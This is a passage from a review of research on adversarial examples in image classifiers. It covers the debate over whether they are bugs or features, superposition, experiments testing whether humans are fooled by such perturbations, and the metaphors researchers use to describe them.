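Crawford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a score to sort adversarial examples into the two kinds. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs, written f̄. The score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x')\big)}{\rho}.$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two lists of probabilities are. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two normal images, one from the original class and one from the class that the attacked network now chooses. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affected them, and the researchers call such examples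 "adversarial bugs".

The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that scored below 0.10. A dash marks a budget with no reported figure.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
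| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, bugs were therefore common at very small budgets and almost absent at the usual 8/255. The exact share depends on the cut-off, since only 23.1% of the examples at 1/255 scored below 0.01. The adversarially trained network had a high share of bugs at 8/255, but far fewer attacks on it succeeded.

Two checks support the distinction. In the first, the researchers made adversarial examples with PGD and with Nakkiran's method, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network still gave the target label to 95.1% of the PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of Nakkiran's. It gave the original label to 85.7% of Nakkiran's examples. In the second, the relabelling experiment, Nakkiran's perturbations gave 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, close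 to the 10% expected from guessing.

The share of bugs falls as the budget grows, perhaps partly because the attack goes further past the boundary. A perturbation that barely crosses the attacked network's boundary may leave the copies' outputs almost unchanged, even if it moves the image along a pattern that they all use. A larger perturbation in the same direction would cross the copies' boundaries too and score higher. If the copies share a fault because of their common design, the score also counts it as a use of the data.

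The first problem does not affect the earlier measurement of how large a perturbation must be to alter the patterns that the copies share. The average L-infinity size of that perturbation was 0.013 (a little over 3/255) for ordinary networks and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarially trained ones. Even if better training removed every quirk specific to one network, an attacker working within the usual limit on perturbation size could still mislead an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on most images.

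Sharpness-aware minimisation greatly reduced the share of bugs at small budgets and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it didn't make the shared patterns more robust. This is further evidence for two mechanisms, because a single weakness would be unlikely to produce both results.

### Changing one suspected cause at a time

Li and colleagues, in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to isolate possible causes with controlled experiments. Their test of linearity, described earlier, was inconclusive about accuracy. Their most informative test kept the network design, the number of classes and the number of images the same, and changed only the kind of data. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of three datasets, with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class:

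- In the "style" dataset, the classes were the unedited photographs and ten photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures.
- In the "content" dataset, the classes were 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- In the "band" dataset, each class consisted of random pixels within its own range of brightness, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47.

Classifiers were more robust when the distance between classes was larger relative to the distance within them. The style classifier was the easiest to mislead and the band classifier the hardest. Making the brightness ranges overlap made the band classifier less robust.

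This shows that the data affect robustness, but the three tasks also differ in how hard a robust solution is to find. In the band dataset, an image's average brightness identifies its class, and moving that average halfway to the next class means changing every pixel by about 12 brightness levels. In the style dataset, a fairly small change can move an image from one class to another, so part of the measured vulnerability may come from changes to the true label.

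Li and colleagues also found that robustness fell as the number of MNIST digits a network had to distinguish rose from two to ten, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. On CIFAR-10, they removed the training images that ten shallow networks had always misclassified. The resulting network was more robust than one trained after removing the same number of images at random, though its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower. This fits Nakkiran's finding that making a network fit awkward examples can make its boundary fragile.

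Other tests changed the network's output. A standard classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one raises another. A network without this constraint was less confident on adversarial examples. It was more accurate than the standard network for perturbations below 0.1 per pixel, but less accurate for larger ones. Replacing the final linear layer with units that respond to inputs near a learned pattern improved accuracy under stronger attacks.

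All these tests used the one-step gradient sign method. Li and colleagues chose a weak attack because a strong one might have hidden the differences between networks. But the replacement units can have almost no gradient far from their patterns, so gradient masking may explain some of their apparent robustness.

The researchers also criticised studies of defences that remove a suspected cause and only check whether robustness improves. They argued that to show the cause matters, one should also make it worse and check that robustness falls. By that standard, the data and the training both matter. Ordinary training on Engstrom and colleagues' filtered images produced a partly robust network. Longer training on Nakkiran's black and white images, with the data unchanged, turned a robust network into a fragile one.

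### Do robust networks have less superposition because they drop fragile features?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the explanation based on non-robust features with the one based on superposition. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent and so reduces superposition.

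The experiments use Gorton and Lewis's toy network, which has 100 features. At four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, adversarial training made the network drop more features than ordinary training did. Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) to represent robust features and 70 faint ones (multiplied by 0.2) to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity level, while the ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

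The design almost guarantees this exact match, so it is less impressive than it looks. At 90% sparsity, a typical input has a length of about 9.4. The attack may change the input by a tenth of the average length, or about 0.94. An active faint feature has a value of only about 0.19, so the attack can create or erase one several times over. A strong feature also counts 900 times as much as a faint one in the squared error.

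The faint features also differ from Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. The network reconstructs its input rather than predicting class labels, so "non-robust" here just means small. Elimadi acknowledges that this is an approximation.

The first experiment suggests that the pressure to reduce interference may instead come first and lead to the loss of features. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was more fragile than the others before training, yet adversarial training still made the network drop more of them, possibly because their directions overlapped.

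The link between fewer features and less superposition follows almost directly from how superposition is measured. Elimadi uses Gorton and Lewis's measure, which depends on the total squared length of the feature directions, so dropping features lowers it unless the others grow. The sparsity levels also came from the range in which adversarial training had a consistent effect. Outside that range, both kinds of training kept or dropped similar sets of features.

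The evidence for the first step is better in image classifiers, where Crawford and colleagues needed much larger perturbations to alter the shared features of adversarially trained networks. Nobody has shown the whole chain in such a network. If the chain is right, it also weakens part of the case for superposition as a cause. Gorton and Lewis treated the drop in superposition after adversarial training as evidence that superposition matters for robustness, but the drop could be a side effect of discarding fragile features.

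### What each explanation predicts

The researchers who proposed each explanation made some of the predictions in the table, and the others follow from their arguments. "Larger models" means networks with more parameters, given the same images at the same resolution.

| Explanation | Transfer | Look of perturbations | Effect of adversarial training | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | High between models that resemble the same linear classifier | A pattern that follows the model's weights | Makes the network less linear | More robust only if they become less linear |
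| Tilted boundary | High if models tilt along the same low-variance directions | Faint patterns that hardly occur in natural images | Reduces the tilt | Less robust if they overfit more |
| High-dimensional geometry | Possible between accurate models that make similar decisions | No particular look | Improves robustness only up to a limit set by the data and the error rate | More robust if they make fewer errors |
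| Predictive patterns | High between models that learn the same fragile patterns | Patterns typical of the wrong class, which people may not recognise | Removes fragile patterns and some ordinary accuracy | No gain from size alone |
| Superposition | High between networks that arrange their features similarly | Like noise, because many unrelated features change slightly | Reduces overlap and the number of features | More robust if dimensions increase faster than features |
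| Too little data or too small a model | High between models with similar gaps in what they have learned | Often a mixture of differences between classes | Works on training images but less well on new ones | More robust if training finds the robust solution |

Transfer can't decide between these explanations, because all of them allow it under some conditions. Larger models would be a better test, but researchers usually change the amount of data and computing power at the same time. The smaller network that beat a larger one on CIFAR-10 had trained on more images, for example. These experiments would separate the explanations more clearly:

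- **Change how well a faint pattern predicts the label.** Researchers could add the same barely visible pattern to several training sets, making it agree with the label 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. If predictive patterns cause the vulnerability, networks should become easier to mislead with the pattern as its agreement rises, and the resulting adversarial examples should transfer.
- **Change superposition without adversarial training.** The comparison of the original and redesigned InceptionV1, suggested earlier, would do this. Researchers could also increase the overlap and check whether the network becomes more fragile.
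- **Repeat the sorting of adversarial examples at a fixed distance past the boundary.** If the share of bugs still falls as the budget grows, then larger budgets really do lead attacks to use different weaknesses. If it stays the same, the original result mostly reflected how far the attacks went past the boundary.
- **Add new photographs while keeping the network and the training method fixed.** A shortage of data predicts a steady gain in robustness. If robustness stops improving while the network still misclassifies images whose labels have clearly not changed, the remaining cause must lie in the network or its training.

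## Do people have them too? The comparison with optical illusions

In 2017, OpenAI introduced adversarial examples to general readers as "like optical illusions for machines". The phrase implies that these errors are quirks of perception and that people have a similar weakness, even if the details differ. Researchers can test part of this comparison by showing adversarial examples to people.

In December 2017, WIRED described adversarial examples as "hallucinations for algorithms." The comparison is misleading because a hallucination has no outside cause, while a network that labels a panda "gibbon" is responding to a pattern that someone put in the image. The word is also misleading because it now usually refers to false statements that chatbots make up.

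WIRED later published a different view. After Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on non-robust features, Louise Matsakis wrote in the magazine that the algorithms are "not hallucinating—they're seeing something that people don't", as quoted by MIT News. Santurkar, one of the researchers, said that "you don't see these things that are really predictive", according to the same article. Matsakis's description fits many adversarial examples, but not the ones that Nakkiran built to mislead a single network. It also holds only if people don't respond to the patterns at all, and experiments suggest that they do, very slightly.

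### Images flashed for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran the first thorough test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so they relied on transfer from networks to people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks an extra layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and easy to see.

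Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed to interrupt further processing. People then pressed a button to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The exposure was so short that they also made mistakes on unaltered pictures.

A perturbation might cause errors simply by making a picture harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues used two controls to check this:

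- They turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. This kept the amount and texture of the change but broke its fit with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.
- They also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choice was cat or dog. Poor image quality alone would not favour either answer.

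In the second control, people chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. When the correct answer was one of the choices, most people were less accurate on adversarial images than on images with flipped perturbations: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

The effect on people was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants as Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. They estimate that adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. Elsayed and colleagues' attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against the two test networks, which had not been used to make the images.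 MIT Technology Review's headline, *human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018), is hard to reconcile with that gap.

The images generally didn't mislead people who could look for as long as they liked. In a version of the cat and dog task with no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues measured an error rate of 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for the control. They accept that the perturbations may have hidden useful parts of the pictures, which could also explain some of the original effect.

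Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which have little time to act in a 63-millisecond glimpse, help people resist the perturbations. The networks they used had no such connections. They also raised the possibility that people have weaknesses of their own that attacks on such networks don't find. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, point out that a network without feedback can carry out the same computation as one with feedback if it has enough layers. So even if feedback does protect people, a network could in principle get the same protection without it.

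### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people can work out which label a machine gave an image. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and, in most of them, told people to "think like a machine". Five used fooling images, which show nothing recognisable. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture.

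Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated how often people agreed on average:

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images with shapes or textures | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
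| The same | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, asking "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
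| Objects with a misleading texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on two images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people guessing without seeing the images would have scored 45% by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the images. Agreement was still better than chance, but much of it came from a few images that plainly resembled their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence.

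Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. One image showed a glowing orange curve, which a network labelled "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People had to choose between "volcano" and three labels that fit the curve about as well, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten images with alternatives like these, they chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People could evidently rule out labels that didn't fit, but couldn't pick the network's label from several that did.

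People didn't find a label easier to guess when networks agreed on it. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were tempting, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. For new static-like images made with a gradient attack, people's choices were at chance. Tempting alternatives lower agreement and random ones raise it, so neither design gives a single true rate of agreement between people and networks.

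Correctly guessing the machine's label is different from making its mistake. One of the photographs with a noisy patch shows a daisy that a network labels "jaguar". A person might notice that the patch looks a little like a jaguar and still see a daisy. Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier's output can't represent this difference, because some label always has to get the highest score.

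They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda photograph, since its perturbation is too faint to see. Dujmović and colleagues replied that poor eyesight can't be the main reason people and networks differ. Networks also make errors when an image's colours or an object's pose change, and people see these changes clearly but ignore them.

### A slight bias without a time limit

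In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations much closer in size to those that researchers use on networks, with limits of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions had the same visible content, so people could not base their choice on it.

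Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants and a different pair of pictures:

- In the first, one version of a cat picture, for example, had a perturbation that made networks more confident in "cat", and the other had one that made them less confident. People may simply have chosen the sharper picture.
- The second compared a perturbation towards a wrong class with its own mirror image. This matched the size and texture of the two changes, though one may still have been easier to see.
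- The third compared perturbations towards two different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". The researchers asked about both classes in turn, so a general preference for one picture couldn't produce the predicted answers to both questions.

In all three experiments, people favoured the version that networks favoured. Averaged over the perturbation sizes, they chose it about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the smallest size in the third experiment, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The attack had no access to this network's gradients either, so lacking access to a brain's gradients can't explain the whole gap between people and the network. However, networks resemble one another more than they resemble a brain.

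The people made few errors when they had to name the object in a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 steps, so they were not making the same mistake as the networks. The perturbation only influenced a choice for which they had little else to go on.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias to subtle statistical regularities in photographs that both people and networks are sensitive to. In another experiment, people chose perturbations from a self-attention network (the design behind vision transformers) over those from a convolutional network about 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. If shared sensitivity to these regularities explains the bias, people respond to some of the fragile patterns that networks use, but give them very little weight.

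Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both suggest that someone might use such perturbations to influence how people react to a photograph, for example by making a politician look less trustworthy, but neither team tested this. A bias of a few points towards "cat" doesn't show that the method works for trustworthiness, or that it would affect a decision when people have other reasons for making it.

### Changing what people see

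It is hard to define what would count as fooling a person who has unlimited time, because the label that counts as correct when testing a network is usually the one people would give. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a cat to everyone who studies it, one could say either that it fooled them or that it is now a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the answers of people with limited time against those of people with unlimited time. To test people with no time limit, researchers need another standard, such as what was in front of the camera.

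*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) provides the strongest evidence that small changes can affect people in this way. It used adversarially trained networks to generate perturbations small enough that researchers had presumed human perception would stay stable. The perturbations nevertheless strongly disrupted people's category reports or shifted them to a chosen category. Perturbations made against ordinary networks don't have this effect.

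Something similar happens by accident in tests of defences. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a robust classifier within the usual limit of 8/255. The successful ones "not infrequently" affected what people saw in a similar way. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise judged that many of the attacked images their best network got wrong no longer matched their labels. In such cases, the attack has partly changed what the picture shows, and it is unclear whether either the network or the person is mistaken.

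A viewer may notice that a picture has been altered and still name the object correctly, while a network gets it wrong. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at detecting perturbations of 8/255. *SCOOTER* collected more than 30,000 ratings of adversarial images made without a limit on pixel changes. People could easily tell these images from authentic photographs, although earlier work had called such changes imperceptible.

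### Do robust networks classify images as people do?

Perturbations from robust networks affect people more, which might suggest that adversarial training gives a network something like human vision. Some evidence from the brain also suggests this. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) compares robust networks with the corresponding biological representations. The "wormholes" paper reports that robust networks can predict which faint changes to an image will strongly affect particular sites in the brain. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses altered images to control the activity of groups of neurons.

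These results concern the brain's response to particular changes, and a network could predict that response well but still separate cats from dogs differently than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested where robust networks draw the boundaries between classes. They compared four adversarially trained ImageNet networks in pairs. For each pair, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes, such as "golden retriever" and "race car".

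This gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit, and ten people judged each picture. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted an individual's choice about 85% to 87% of the time. The four networks matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make them disagree with another network. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched that choice about half the time.

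The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each choice a person made. The four networks' scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose, which makes that figure weaker evidence of a difference between people and networks than it seems. But a network that classified pictures as people do could still have scored well above the others. In Reznik and colleagues' simulations, such a network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and none of the four came close to that.

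The comparison is fairer with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks agreed with people no more often than the others did. Every picture was one that some robust networks disagreed on, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday photographs.

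Adversarial training doesn't directly determine a network's answers for pictures that differ from every training photograph by more than the budget, which is 4/255 here. The noise-like images in the perceptual manifolds of Salvatore and colleagues' robust networks suggest the same problem.

Reznik and colleagues didn't compare robust networks with ordinary ones, so their results don't contradict the evidence that robust training brings networks somewhat closer to people. They cite earlier work, using small images, in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it classified an image differently from an ordinary one. When two robust networks classified an image differently, however, people often couldn't recognise anything in it.

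### How far the comparison with illusions holds

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that no known optical illusion is an adversarial example. Illusions such as the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to switch between two orientations, depend on a particular arrangement of lines. Nobody can turn an arbitrary photograph into a Necker cube by changing it imperceptibly. But an attacker can use imperceptible changes to make an ordinary network misclassify almost any photograph, and can usually choose which wrong answer it gives.

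A change of at most 1% of the pixel range, about 2.5 steps out of 255, can make a standard network label a photograph of bananas "crocodile". The crocodile conjecture is that no change of that size could make a person do the same. To disprove it, someone would have to get people to choose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking straight at such a picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Elsayed and colleagues' result falls well short of this standard. Their changes were much larger, and the pairs of classes were already similar. People saw the images so briefly that they were right only about 75% of the time even without a perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes were close to the size in the conjecture and moved people's choices by two points, in a task designed to reveal any influence at all.

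The conjecture requires a method that works for any photograph and any wrong answer, but under the usual definition even a single picture that reliably misled people after a tiny change would be an adversarial example. Researchers also can't search for weaknesses in a brain as they do in a network. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can design images to fool one individual's visual system. The experiments so far therefore show that people resist attacks designed for networks, but can't show whether they would resist attacks designed for people.

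Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that an illusion takes skill and effort to create, whereas one step along the gradient is often enough to mislead a network. Part of this difference arises because someone designing an illusion has no gradient to follow. Borji also notes that illusions exploit many different functions, such as judging motion or grouping shapes, while an image classifier has only one task. Many illusions make people misjudge a length or a shade without changing which object they think they see, so they are a poor match for an error in which a network labels a panda as a gibbon.

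Some illusions may be more common than these arguments suggest. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, studied the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes the sound a listener hears. They drew 200 common words at random and found 147 with sounds they expected to be vulnerable. They then dubbed a recording of each of the 147 over a video of someone mouthing a slightly different word. Listeners misheard 24.8% of the words with the video and 10.0% with the sound alone. They also picked 32 promising sentences from a sample of 300, and for these the video raised the error rate from 13.4% to 32.8%. One listener, for example, heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates".

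So a simple method can produce an illusion from a good deal of ordinary speech. But Guan and Valiant say this isn't strictly the human equivalent of an adversarial example, because a badly dubbed video is not very close to anything people normally encounter. The listener's error is also reasonable, since lip movements usually help people understand speech.

The best argument for the comparison is that both illusions and adversarial examples can arise from rules that normally work. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that psychologists have long used illusions to discover the assumptions built into human vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. One theory is that people who live among rectangular buildings learn to read such angles as the corners of boxes, which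 is normally useful. An attacker who uses a non-robust feature also exploits a rule that normally works. The comparison fails for adversarial examples that exploit an accident of one training run, because they involve no useful rule.

OpenAI's comparison therefore reasonably explains why many of these errors happen, but it is misleading about who makes them and how often. People are only slightly sensitive to the changes that fool networks, and known illusions need specially made pictures. A closer comparison would be an illusion that anyone with access to the viewer's brain could add to almost any photograph, freely choosing what the viewer would see.

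## Blind spot, noise, bug and Clever Hans: words used by researchers

OpenAI compared adversarial examples to optical illusions for general readers, but technical papers use figures of speech too. Several date from the earliest work on adversarial examples in neural networks, and most imply something about what the examples are or what causes them.

### Blind spot

Szegedy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote of blind spots, but placed them in the training algorithms. In the eye, a blind spot is a small patch of the retina with no receptors, so light that falls there produces no signal.

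Szegedy and colleagues suggested in the same paper that there is an adversarial example near virtually every test image. If so, nearly every photograph that a network classifies correctly is close to one that it gets wrong. This differs from a car's blind spots, which are confined to small areas that a driver can learn.

Networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence, so "blind spot" is also misleading when it suggests a missing signal. In an article for KDnuggets, Goodfellow mentions a network that labelled roughly 70% of random noise images "horse" with high confidence, so it was responding too readily to images that contained no object.

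Crawford and colleagues use "blind spot" more narrowly, for adversarial examples that one trained network gets wrong and separately trained copies get right. The term fits these better, because the copies can correct the error much as one eye covers the other's blind spot. But even these errors are not rare, since Nakkiran searched for them and found one for almost every CIFAR-10 image.

### Noise

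The perturbation in the panda picture looks like coloured static, and many papers call such patterns "adversarial noise". But Szegedy and colleagues described their perturbations as "non-random" from the start, and in their tests random noise of the same size caused far fewer errors.

A perturbation can look random even when its origin is clear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and the worst perturbation for that model follows the sign of each weight. They remarked that a person would not readily recognise this perturbation as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. "Noise" here describes how the pattern looks to a person, but it is a poor description of what the pattern contains, since networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples learned from such patterns to classify normal photographs.

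The phrase "robust to noise" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model tolerates grainy photographs or that it withstands PGD attacks, which is much harder.

### Imperceptible

Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations "imperceptible" in one place and "hardly perceptible" in another. Both terms are claims about what viewers can see, but the researchers did not test any viewers.

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that some perturbations, including the panda perturbation, are too small for an 8-bit image file to record.

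Other adversarial changes are easy to see. In one experiment, a researcher wore glasses with a patterned frame, and a face recognition system identified her as a male colleague 88% of the time. In less clear cases, visibility depends on how large a change is allowed, the screen and how carefully the viewer looks. A change of 8/255 may go unnoticed in a thumbnail but be obvious when someone enlarges the picture.

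In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow says that he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write Szegedy and colleagues' paper, and that the perturbation need not be small or imperceptible. He says researchers limit its size to keep the correct label the same, and that ideally the limit would be as large as possible without changing any correct labels. He calls it a common misconception that the limit is meant to keep perturbations invisible.

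He illustrates the difficulty with MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest two digits with different labels, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Random changes of up to 0.3 per pixel move an image farther, by 4.8, yet leave a 4 looking like a 4. The L-infinity norm ranks the two changes correctly, because turning one digit into another requires changing some pixel by at least 0.76.

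In Goodfellow's broadest example, a leading vision model gave his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag only one tag, "material". He counts this as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model. Definitions based on distance would exclude it, since nobody altered the photograph.

### Bug and feature

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* borrows an old joke about software companies calling a fault intentional. A bug is a mistake that a programmer can fix without changing the program's purpose. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that it would be "good news" if adversarial examples were only bugs, because better models might then get rid of them.

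*Ironing out the squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a trained network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs in the parts the tests don't cover. The essay notes that the transfer of adversarial examples between networks counts against this comparison, because separately written programs would be unlikely to have the same bugs.

"Feature" has two meanings in the title. In the joke, a feature is something the designers intended. In the paper, it is a function that turns an image into a number, and nobody designed the features that make networks vulnerable. A reader who knows only the joke might think Ilyas and colleagues were defending the errors as intended or harmless.

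The title is also stronger than the paper's claim. The researchers accept in a footnote that vulnerability can have other causes, and they later listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make.

Even so, later papers took their terms from the title. Nakkiran answered within months with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Li and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, and Gorton and Lewis in 2025 with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. By 2026, Crawford and colleagues were using "adversarial bugs" as a technical term for examples that don't rely on predictive patterns.

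This shared vocabulary made the papers easy to compare and gave researchers a testable question. But it also suggests that every adversarial example belongs to one of two kinds. Nakkiran found that which kind turns up depends on the search method, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

The category of bugs also combines causes that have little in common. Engstrom and colleagues include both overfitting, which better training can reduce, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If one of the inevitability theorems applied to photographs, that geometry would make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier, although "bug" normally means a fault that can be fixed.

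### Artefacts, a third possibility

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) suggests that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise from the way an instrument processes a signal. Buckner argues that the debate overlooked this possibility. Critics treated the patterns as random noise, while defenders treated them as real properties of the data.

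The bright spots that lens flare leaves in a photograph, for example, aren't objects in the scene, but they aren't random either. Someone who understands lenses can use them to work out where the light came from. Similarly, the Doppler effect can make a naive listener think that a passing train's horn has changed its note, but weather forecasters use the effect to measure speed.

Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding sine waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot therefore marks the position of the jump correctly but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone measure the rhythm, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

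Neural networks are known to produce artefacts. For example, some early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the step that enlarges the image and reduced it by changing that step. Buckner thinks particular design choices may also produce some of the non-robust features in classifiers.

The "riddle" in his title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but also "grue", which means green before some future date and blue after it. Goodman asked why scientists should expect the next emerald to be green instead of grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the kinds of similarity that help them predict things.

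Neural networks don't share our evolutionary history, so they may use patterns that people would never consider. Quine expected mature sciences to give up intuitive similarity in favour of whatever predicts best. Buckner concludes that a pattern's strangeness is not enough reason to reject it. Many animals, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and can see real differences in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most people.

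The relabelling experiments can't rule out artefacts, because an artefact can predict the label too. If photographs of cats reliably produce a certain pattern inside networks of one design, other networks of that design can learn from it. To separate artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data. A pattern that appears with every method is less likely to be an artefact.

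By this test, the evidence is mixed. Networks of several designs learned useful patterns from Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations, but Li and colleagues' results with networks that learn without labels may mean that these patterns are artefacts of one way of training.

Buckner's proposal has weaknesses. He concedes that "artefact" is hard to define, since whether a pattern is unwanted depends on how it is used. He also says that the combinations of weak patterns that Goh studied are robust and suggests that scientists might keep them, but the combination that Goh found in CIFAR-10 was fragile.

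The word "artifact" can cause confusion, because Szegedy and colleagues had used it in nearly the opposite sense. They denied that the perturbations were "a random artifact of learning", meaning an accident of one training run. The comparison with lens flare applies only to what happens inside the network, because the perturbation itself is in the image, where an attacker put it.

### Clever Hans

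Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* opens with a horse called Clever Hans. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten toured Germany with the horse, which tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. An investigation under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found that the horse was responding to visual cues from the people around it and couldn't answer when it couldn't see their faces.

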